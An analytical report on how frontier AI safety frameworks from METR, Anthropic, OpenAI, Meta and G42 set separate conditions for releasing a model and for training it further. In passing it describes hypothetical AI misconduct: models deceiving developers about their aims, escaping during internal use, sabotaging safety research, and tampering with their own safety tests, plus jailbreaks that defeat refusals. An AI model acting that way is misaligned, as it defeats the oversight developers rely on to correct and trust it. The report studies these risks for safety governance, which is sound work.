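# Releasing a model and training it further: how frontier AI safety frameworks separate the two decisions

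## What is being decided: release, internal use and further training

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a running comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

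The frameworks address whether a developer should offer a model to people outside the company and whether it should go on training, either the same model or a stronger one. The Seoul text set a single condition for both decisions: the signatories would develop and deploy further only if the remaining risk stayed below their thresholds. Several of the frameworks instead set separate conditions for release and training, so a developer can keep building on a model that is too dangerous to sell. The separate conditions may reflect how the risks change from stage to stage, and may also reflect the developers' commercial interest.

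### From threshold to decision

Most frameworks rest on a promise that if a model has a certain ability, the developer will hold back until certain safeguards are in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example. The capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers the promise, is the ability to coach an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10 per cent) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The imagined attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

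If a model crosses that line, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice from it. The developer must also store the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them, because anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its refusals. A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

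Nobody can test for such an ability directly, because that would mean having novices build weapons. Developers instead use laboratory tasks with harmless materials or, more commonly, question sets that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test very probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Some developers therefore act when a model comes close to the ability, before it is shown to have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices towards such weapons.

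The developer must then judge whether its safeguards are good enough. It usually has a team attack them, and some frameworks also call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A framework's release condition is what it requires before a developer releases a model, and its training condition is what it requires before training may continue. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) was an early example of separating the two, with deployment depending on safeguards against misuse and further training depending on security. It considered a model that raises the risk of biological weapons. If the developer cannot stop users, including its own staff, from getting help with such weapons, it must not deploy the model. If it cannot protect the model's weights from theft, it must secure them as well as it can and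 build no more models with such abilities until its security improves.

According to METR's later comparison, wide access lets third parties exploit a dangerous ability, while continued training is dangerous because the model becomes more worth stealing but its protection stays the same. It may also be possible to detect and fix some problems only during training, such as a model deceiving its developers about its aims.

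METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and six had both. Two of those six, from G42 and Meta, separate the decisions in different ways. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if protection against misuse is inadequate, and pauses further development of the model's capabilities if security is inadequate. Meta sets a higher threshold for stopping development than for withholding release. It does not release a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophic attack, but it stops development only if the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Under G42's wording, a company might continue to sell a model that it must stop improving. This cannot happen under Meta's framework, because any risk serious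 enough to stop development is also serious enough to stop release.

### The stages of a model's life

A model begins with pretraining, in which it learns general abilities from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The model's weights can be stolen as soon as the first copy is saved.

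The developer then uses reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for succeeding at tasks such as solving a mathematical problem or writing code that works. Earlier progress came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. The same experts find that, since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from RL and other training after pretraining, and from extra computing power when the model is used.

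Safety training uses much the same methods to reward the model for refusing dangerous requests. Engineers also build filters around the model to block harmful questions and answers. These steps do not follow a strict order, because developers go back and forth between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

The developer's own staff and automated systems may then use the model for practical work, often before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish this internal deployment from development, when a tool exists but does no real work yet. Internally deployed systems often run with fewer safeguards. Some are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and some have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or launching training runs. In its primer *AI Behind Closed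 Doors* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research expects companies to deploy the most advanced future systems internally first.

External deployment, or release, can happen in stages. In a limited release, the developer gives access only to selected users, such as vetted security researchers. In a general release, anyone can sign up, usually to use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can later cut off this kind of access, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

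By then, work on a successor is often under way. The successor may be pretrained from scratch or built by training the old model further. The old model can help by writing code, running experiments, or producing answers for another model to learn from (distillation). Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal deployment as upstream of release, because what a company does with its best model in private affects what it can offer the public later, and how soon.

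Some of these steps are harder to undo than others. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by closing their access, and it can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that training is harder to undo, because a thief can steal a model's weights even after everyone has stopped running and training it. Deleting the weights would help if no one had already copied them, but the developer would lose its whole investment.

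### What "further training" can mean

Further training is any training that happens after a model crosses a threshold. The phrase covers four activities, with quite different risks.

A developer may simply finish a run it has begun. If a test halfway through pretraining shows that the model has already crossed a capability threshold, stopping would lose much of the money spent so far, but continuing would produce a model whose final abilities nobody has measured.

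A developer may add RL to a model whose pretraining is complete. This can improve the model's abilities considerably without making it larger, so a training condition that covered only bigger pretraining runs would miss much of recent progress. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers somewhat behind the leaders, tries to cover both larger pretraining runs and later improvements. It calls for a full set of tests whenever a model has at least four times the effective computing power of the last one tested, and also every six months, to detect improvements made after the main training. METR's 2023 page was broader still and counted better tools and better prompting as ways of scaling up a model.

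The developer may train the model to be safer. A halt that covered this work would rule out that remedy, so METR's template defines a halt as a stop to improving the general capabilities of the model and of any other model at least as capable. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests falls outside the halt. Other training is harder to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to classify this as safety work.

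The developer may instead train a larger successor. Any dangerous ability would then be in a model that does not exist yet, so the developer has to argue from forecasts. Under METR's template, the developer makes a safety case before each such step and gets approval from an outside party. The safety case has to establish that the next round of training will not cross any threshold for which the safeguards are missing.

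A developer that pauses "training" might stop all of this or only part of it. It could suspend RL on its newest model and still begin pretraining the next one, which would give up much less than stopping all training.

### Four possible outcomes

Two decisions with two answers each give four outcomes once a model crosses a threshold. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Release and train on | A model is good at breaking into computers, but its filters survive every attack and its weights are well guarded, so the company sells it and starts on the next. |
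| Release but halt training | The filters are good enough for the present model, but foreign spies could steal a stronger one, so the company sells what it has and builds nothing more capable. |
| Withhold but train on | Testers keep talking a model into giving advice on dangerous pathogens, so the company keeps it off the market and goes on improving it in a secure data centre. |
| Stop both | A model tampers with its own safety tests and nobody can explain why, so the company shelves it and suspends all work on more capable models. |

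The table does not specify whether the company uses the model internally. A company that withholds a model from release and continues training it may bar its staff from using it, or may give a thousand of its engineers access. METR's 2023 biological-weapons example would rule out giving engineers access for as long as they, too, could get the dangerous help from the model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that developers may increasingly choose to cut back external deployment for competitive gain. A company can use a withheld model to speed up its own research, and can distill some of its abilities into a smaller model that it does sell. So a company's decision to keep a powerful model from the public does not establish that it acted out of caution.

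### When the separation is principled

Three criteria can distinguish a principled separation from a convenient one. Each condition must address a risk that arises at the stage it governs. It must hold even when following it is burdensome. Those who set it would also have to accept the same reasoning if the burdens were reversed.

Applying the first criterion mostly means comparing the framework with the stages above. Resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to do things it would otherwise refuse) is a sensible condition for release, because customers are the people who try them. It would be nearly useless as a condition for training, because a thief who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether, and a model can deceive its developers before it has any customers.

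A developer's actions show how much it will give up to follow a safety framework, but a condition that has never constrained anyone provides little evidence of this. Better evidence comes from cases in which buyers are waiting for a model, or in which halting would give a rival the lead.

METR's template for smaller developers provides a good test of the demand for reversibility. For chemical and biological weapons, the template requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For a model that can automate AI research, it requires the main safeguards before the company's own staff may use the model: a public plan for keeping the model under control, and a safety case that it will not, for example, sabotage safety research. The stricter condition applies to internal use because the harm would happen inside the company. A developer that defends continued training by arguing that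 a model kept inside the company endangers fewer people should also accept this condition, even if using an automated researcher internally is worth more to it than any sale.

A developer acting out of commercial convenience might avoid declaring that a model has reached a threshold because of the burdens that follow, drop a promise to pause, or make its restraint depend on what competitors do. In the last case, it would answer only for marginal risk, the risk that its model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, discusses all of these in connection with Anthropic's revision of February 2026. Anthropic itself said that the burdens attached to thresholds had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached them.

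Yet Williams and Freund ended up more favourable to the revision than they began. They see a real risk that a company that stops alone will fall behind less careful rivals, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody will keep. Anthropic had also left its existing safeguards in place. The same facts can support either reading, so the weakened promise alone does not establish the commercial one.

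METR's 2023 page already allowed a developer to keep scaling if rivals' conduct posed an unacceptable risk, but only after the developer had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including campaigning hard for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. If a company cites its rivals but makes no such admission, that gives some support to the commercial reading. The support is stronger if the company claims the exception for training but leaves its release condition unchanged.

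## Anthropic: from separate standards to one overall risk judgement

Anthropic published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026, and these follow two designs. In versions 1.0 to 2.2, Anthropic matched each dangerous ability with a fixed set of safeguards, and it required fewer safeguards to continue training a model than to release it. Since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it has instead published regular reports in which it judges whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. It makes that judgement for training and release together, and it promises to delay them only in certain competitive situations.

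### AI Safety Levels and their two standards

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards, with higher numbers for more dangerous models. ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models until May 2025, and ASL-3 was the next level up. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models that dangerous would need.

Each level had a Deployment Standard, which dealt with misuse of a model by customers or Anthropic's own employees, and a Security Standard, which dealt with theft of the model's weights.

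Anthropic linked security to training from the start. The 2023 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* identified dangers that come from building a model, even if no customer ever uses it. Someone might steal the model and use it to make weapons of mass destruction, or the model might escape by itself during internal use. Anthropic proposed "containment measures" against both dangers and made these the test of when it could safely train a model or continue training it.

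*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version of this design, set out both ASL-3 standards in some detail. The Deployment Standard required Anthropic to build several layers of defence and have testers attack them. The defences had to make it highly unlikely that attackers with realistic resources could consistently get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to show that it would find and fix new jailbreaks quickly. It could give trusted users a version with weaker safeguards if vetting, access controls and monitoring provided equal assurance.

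To meet the Security Standard, Anthropic had to be highly protected against most would-be thieves, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted techniques. It did not have to withstand a state that targeted it specifically, or the ten or so private groups with comparable means. Anthropic expected meeting the standard to take the work of roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

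The safeguards depended on which capability threshold a model had reached. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D for AI research and development.

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially helping the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards expected, but not yet defined |
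| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard, and a written case that Anthropic has made the risks from misaligned models acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerating AI progress, to about two years' worth in one | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, with a written case also expected |

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The written case therefore covers actions the model might take on its own, whereas the Security Standard is about what people might do with the model if they stole it.

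Anthropic ran its full tests when a model's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, was at least four times that of the last model tested, or after six months of later improvements. If the company could not show that a model was clearly below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until ASL-3 was ready.

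### The conditions for release and for training

To release a model that had reached CBRN-3, Anthropic had to meet both ASL-3 standards and test the model again to confirm that ASL-4 was unnecessary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had met the standards. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

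Further training required less than release. Anthropic promised that if a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater ability until that standard was in place. In a footnote, Anthropic added that training could continue once the Security Standard was met, "regardless of whether the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is satisfied". If Anthropic had secured a model's weights but testers kept getting past its filters, it would have had to withhold that model but could have trained a stronger one.

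Anthropic foresaw this outcome. It normally published a summary of its tests when it released a model. If it kept a model private and continued training, it expected to give the details to a US government body instead, so the public would have known least about the models that Anthropic considered unfit for release.

Only the footnote makes clear that a failure to prevent misuse would not, by itself, have stopped training. In the opening of the same document, Anthropic describes the policy more simply, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund likewise summarise the original promise as one to pause both development and deployment.

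To decide when to pause, Anthropic would have compared the new model's effective computing power during pretraining with that of the model that had triggered the Security Standard. Once the new model reached the same level, training would have stopped until the standard was in place and Anthropic had established that it was sufficient for the new model. A run could therefore have started before security was ready, as long as it stayed below that level.

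This procedure fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning (RL). The general promise seems broad enough to cover RL that makes an existing model stronger, but Anthropic described no equivalent check during RL. The next full set of tests might therefore have been as much as six months away.

If a standard was not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. To guard against misuse, Anthropic might block certain answers, switch users to a weaker model for one subject, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that disrupted customers least. To prevent theft, it might move the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else.

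If interim measures against misuse also failed, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one until the Deployment Standard was met. It would have to delete the weights if interim security measures failed. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to do either. The harsher remedy makes sense for theft, which is harder to undo than misuse.

Interim measures also seem to have been less useful for training than for release. Anthropic allowed them as a substitute when it stored or deployed an existing model, but a training pause was to last until it met the Security Standard itself. Read literally, the policy might have let Anthropic keep a dangerous model on an isolated network but not train a stronger one.

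### Activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed CBRN-3, but it could no longer rule this out, so its rule required it to proceed as if the model had crossed it.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, which left it unable to say whether the risk was low or high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time a study finished.

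Since CBRN-3 called for both standards, Anthropic had to deal with misuse and theft. It developed classifiers, which are separate AI models that act as filters, to prevent misuse. In October 2024 it had also published plans to search past conversations for signs of misuse and to retrain the classifiers quickly when someone found a new jailbreak. Its security plans included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, preventing unapproved software from running on employees' computers, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

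Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect and released the model, and the policy then allowed the company to train stronger ones. The episode therefore does not show how Anthropic would have behaved with only one of the standards in place. Inadequate filters would have stopped it from selling that one model, while inadequate security would also have stopped it from training any model as capable.

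Anthropic also narrowed this standard, which determined whether training could continue, that month. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the people best placed to take the weights, though it still covered employees without such access.

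Anthropic gave a reason for each of the thresholds affected. At CBRN-3, it was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak that worked on any question was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also thought that the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much. At AI R&D-4, the main danger was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

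The argument about weapons partly supports treating release and training separately. If the danger comes from mass use, most of it arises when the company offers the model to customers, and training in private adds little. But Anthropic's argument depends on a stolen model staying in a few hands. An employee who stole and published the weights would immediately give everyone a model without safeguards.

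The argument about sabotage supports the opposite conclusion, because protecting weights from thieves does little to stop a model from sabotaging its developer. Anthropic saw sabotage as the main danger in automated research, yet it had made the Security Standard sufficient for further training. The written case on misaligned models was supposed to deal with sabotage, but the footnote leaves it unclear whether Anthropic had to complete that case before training a stronger model.

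Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Because of the change's timing, the company never had to determine whether it met the earlier standard, though this does not prove that it would have failed.

### Why Anthropic abandoned fixed conditions

In early 2026, Anthropic's models were approaching another threshold, AI R&D-4. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage by each new, clearly stronger model, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 that day. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

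The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective-action problem, in which a group could achieve something together that no member can achieve alone. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the explanation first given in February, the company says that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others trained and released models without them, the least careful developers would set the pace. The careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, and the world might end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

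Anthropic gave supporting reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would alert governments and other companies, but ambiguous test results made a weak case for joint action. It also said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later levels. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply with them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

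Under the old design, in version 2.2, Anthropic had to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training a model that reached that threshold. It could not have trained a model to CBRN-4 without first specifying the ASL-4 safeguards. If those safeguards had required a level of security it could not reach, it would have had to stop.

Version 2.2 contained an exception that let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

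That exception weakens the collective-action argument for a complete rewrite. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it could have kept its fixed conditions and used the exception when a careless rival appeared. The best reply is that the exception could not have helped if Anthropic was unable to reach the required security while its rivals were all careful. The original policy would then have required a pause, and the dispute over Anthropic's motives centers on whether pausing would have been too great a sacrifice.

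### Risk Reports and the people who approve them

The new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommends a second set for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work. It grades its progress towards these goals but does not treat them as binding.

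The two sets differ most at the higher thresholds. One of these thresholds covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new biological or chemical weapon. For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry go further, with safeguards and security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

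Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This single argument covers both misuse, which Anthropic used to assign to the release decision, and theft, which it used to assign to the training decision. Anthropic has also dropped its rule that pretraining must pause until security is strong enough.

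In place of these conditions, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes how its models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what they can do and how they behave, the safeguards in place, and the risk that remains. The reports cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally.

The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a series of claims about the danger from misaligned models, each with its own degree of confidence. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong covert abilities, and very unlikely that they have severe hidden misalignment affecting all of their behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The conclusion depends on how confident the company is in each claim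 and how much risk it will accept, whereas under the earlier design a standard was either met or not.

Each report also includes a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The company sets no level of risk at which training or release must stop. A security weakness that would once have paused training is now one consideration among others, and Anthropic can decide that the benefits of continuing outweigh it.

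Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Starting a training run triggers neither the report nor the analysis. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain how it decided whether to continue development, but it does not have to make that decision again at any fixed point in a run.

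The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. They also decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's training and release plans. They then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This duty to inform is slightly weaker than in version 2.2, which required them to inform both bodies before moving forward.

The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve a decision to go ahead when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in it. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

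This is a real check on the argument that a company may as well proceed because its rivals will. Its weakness is that Anthropic has not specified who decides when marginal risk has played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer has general authority to interpret the policy and is also one of the two people whose decision would go to the board and the Trust. If those two people justified their decision mainly by the models' benefits, they might not need a vote.

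Outside experts have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers models that cross its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for an independent researcher to properly judge the conclusions. Since version 3.2 (April 2026), the Trust can also request a review, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a training run or a release.

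### When Anthropic promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains the only commitments to delay, and they depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic describes three scenarios.

In one scenario, Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or will do so imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it does. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if it still has no such argument.

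Alternatively, Anthropic's competitors may have strong safety measures. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can do so.

In the remaining scenario, a competitor has adopted a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

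The commitments to delay cover development and deployment together. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to withhold a model that lacked adequate filters while it trained a better model. Appendix A has no such provision, although the words "as needed" would let Anthropic delay only development or only deployment if that were enough to contain the risk. The new commitments are stricter than the old ones in this respect, but they apply in fewer situations.

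Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months away from a highly capable model, and that one of the rivals has poor security. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. It used this kind of close race, with at least one careless company, to justify the new policy. It deliberately left itself free to continue in such a race because it believes that stopping alone would make matters worse.

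Uncertainty about competitors has the same effect. Anthropic accepts that it will often not know enough about them to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Under version 2.2, missing safeguards led to a pause unless Anthropic claimed an exception because of a careless rival. Under Appendix A, Anthropic promises to delay when safeguards are missing only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or that they are all careful. Without evidence about its rivals, Anthropic would have had to keep training paused under the old rule, but it can proceed under the new one.

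The commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Neither commitment would apply to a model that could help design new biological weapons but could not greatly accelerate AI research, even if Anthropic led the field by years.

Much therefore depends on how Anthropic defines automated research, and it has changed the definition more than once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve, which is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity.

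Since version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress that it can plausibly attribute to automated research and that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. It measures this doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

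Doubling the rate would bring two years of growth in one. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing and threefold from better algorithms, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 also settled a case that had been in doubt, in which AI tools do a great deal of research but the pace of progress stays the same because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the trend might continue as before. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect the start of runaway improvement, but it also means that Anthropic could come to depend heavily on automated research without triggering either commitment to delay.

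In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done, according to an amendment to its share prospectus filed on 10 November and quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

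Both statements can be true, but together they complicate how Appendix A applies. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, and it had not concluded this about Mythos 5.2. But the scenario in which Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that it will "imminently" develop, so a decision based on future models might be enough for that scenario to apply. Even then, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

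Outside the three scenarios, the decision is Anthropic's own. The company clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it states that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. It did not specify what would trigger or end such a pause.

Later that month, Anthropic used this kind of freedom to delay pretraining and, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), to pause the general release of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considered a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Version 3.4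 would allow Anthropic to resume pretraining and general release whenever it judged that the benefits justified the risks, unless one of the scenarios in Appendix A applied.

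## OpenAI: a lower threshold for release and a higher one for development

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Both set a lower danger threshold for restricting a model's release than for restricting its training. Anthropic's earlier policy instead separated the two decisions mainly by kind of safeguard.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has used blog posts to describe further conditions on training, some of which apply below its highest level. But as of 4 December 2026, it appears not to have published a new Preparedness Framework.

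### The 2023 beta

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would score its models for risk in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, which included the ability to survive without human help and to do AI research. It would score each model as low, medium, high or critical, once before mitigations and once after. Mitigations might include training the model to refuse requests, removing dangerous material from its training data, or giving access only to trusted users.

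OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after mitigations, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The company could therefore keep developing a model that still scored high, but could not deploy it. A model would score high in cybersecurity if, for example, it could carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan without human help.

The limit on development still allowed work to make a model safer. If OpenAI expected a model to reach critical risk, it had to have mitigations ready by the time the model did. It also needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin critically dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. Protection against theft had to be ready sooner, by the time the model reached high risk as measured before mitigations.

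OpenAI planned to repeat its tests before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. Such tests matter more for training than for release, because a training run, unlike a release, has no obvious moment at which to check the model.

OpenAI would get the score after mitigations by running the same tests on the protected model. That score was a weak basis for deciding whether to continue training. A model that refused every dangerous request would score low, but a thief could remove the refusals, and the company's researchers might be working with a version that never had them. The separate security requirement dealt with only part of this problem. OpenAI dropped the method in version 2 and called it flawed.

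Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate thresholds for deployment and further training. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, approved of the general approach but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

### High and Critical in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two capability levels, which describe what a model can do without safeguards. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

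OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The Critical thresholds for the three categories that OpenAI now tracks are given below, where a "zero-day exploit" is a way of attacking software through a flaw that its makers do not yet know about.

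| Category | Critical capability |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new pathogen as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones. Alternatively, when connected to equipment, it can "complete the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" for a biological threat "without human intervention". |
| Cybersecurity | With tools, the model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human involved. Alternatively, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal. |
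| AI self-improvement | The model is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". The early sign is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". |

In every category, Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Specifying these would not be enough to resume, because OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development. For biological and chemical capabilities, it must also contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

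OpenAI had not written such a standard when it published version 2. It had no Critical models then, and it expected to update the framework before it had one. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), apparently without having published the expected update.

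Version 2 also leaves the extent of the halt unclear. It lacks the beta's exception for safety work, so read literally, it might prevent OpenAI from even training a Critical model to behave better. OpenAI does not specify whether the halt covers only the model that crossed the threshold or also its successors. If it covers only that model, OpenAI could shelve it and start training a larger one, at least until it forecast that the new model would become Critical too.

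OpenAI gave itself more discretion over testing during training. It dropped the rule that tied tests to doublings of computing power, and now picks a suitable point to test during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. The halt depends on OpenAI noticing that a model has become Critical, so this change weakens the training condition, even though the word "halt" makes the condition sound stricter.

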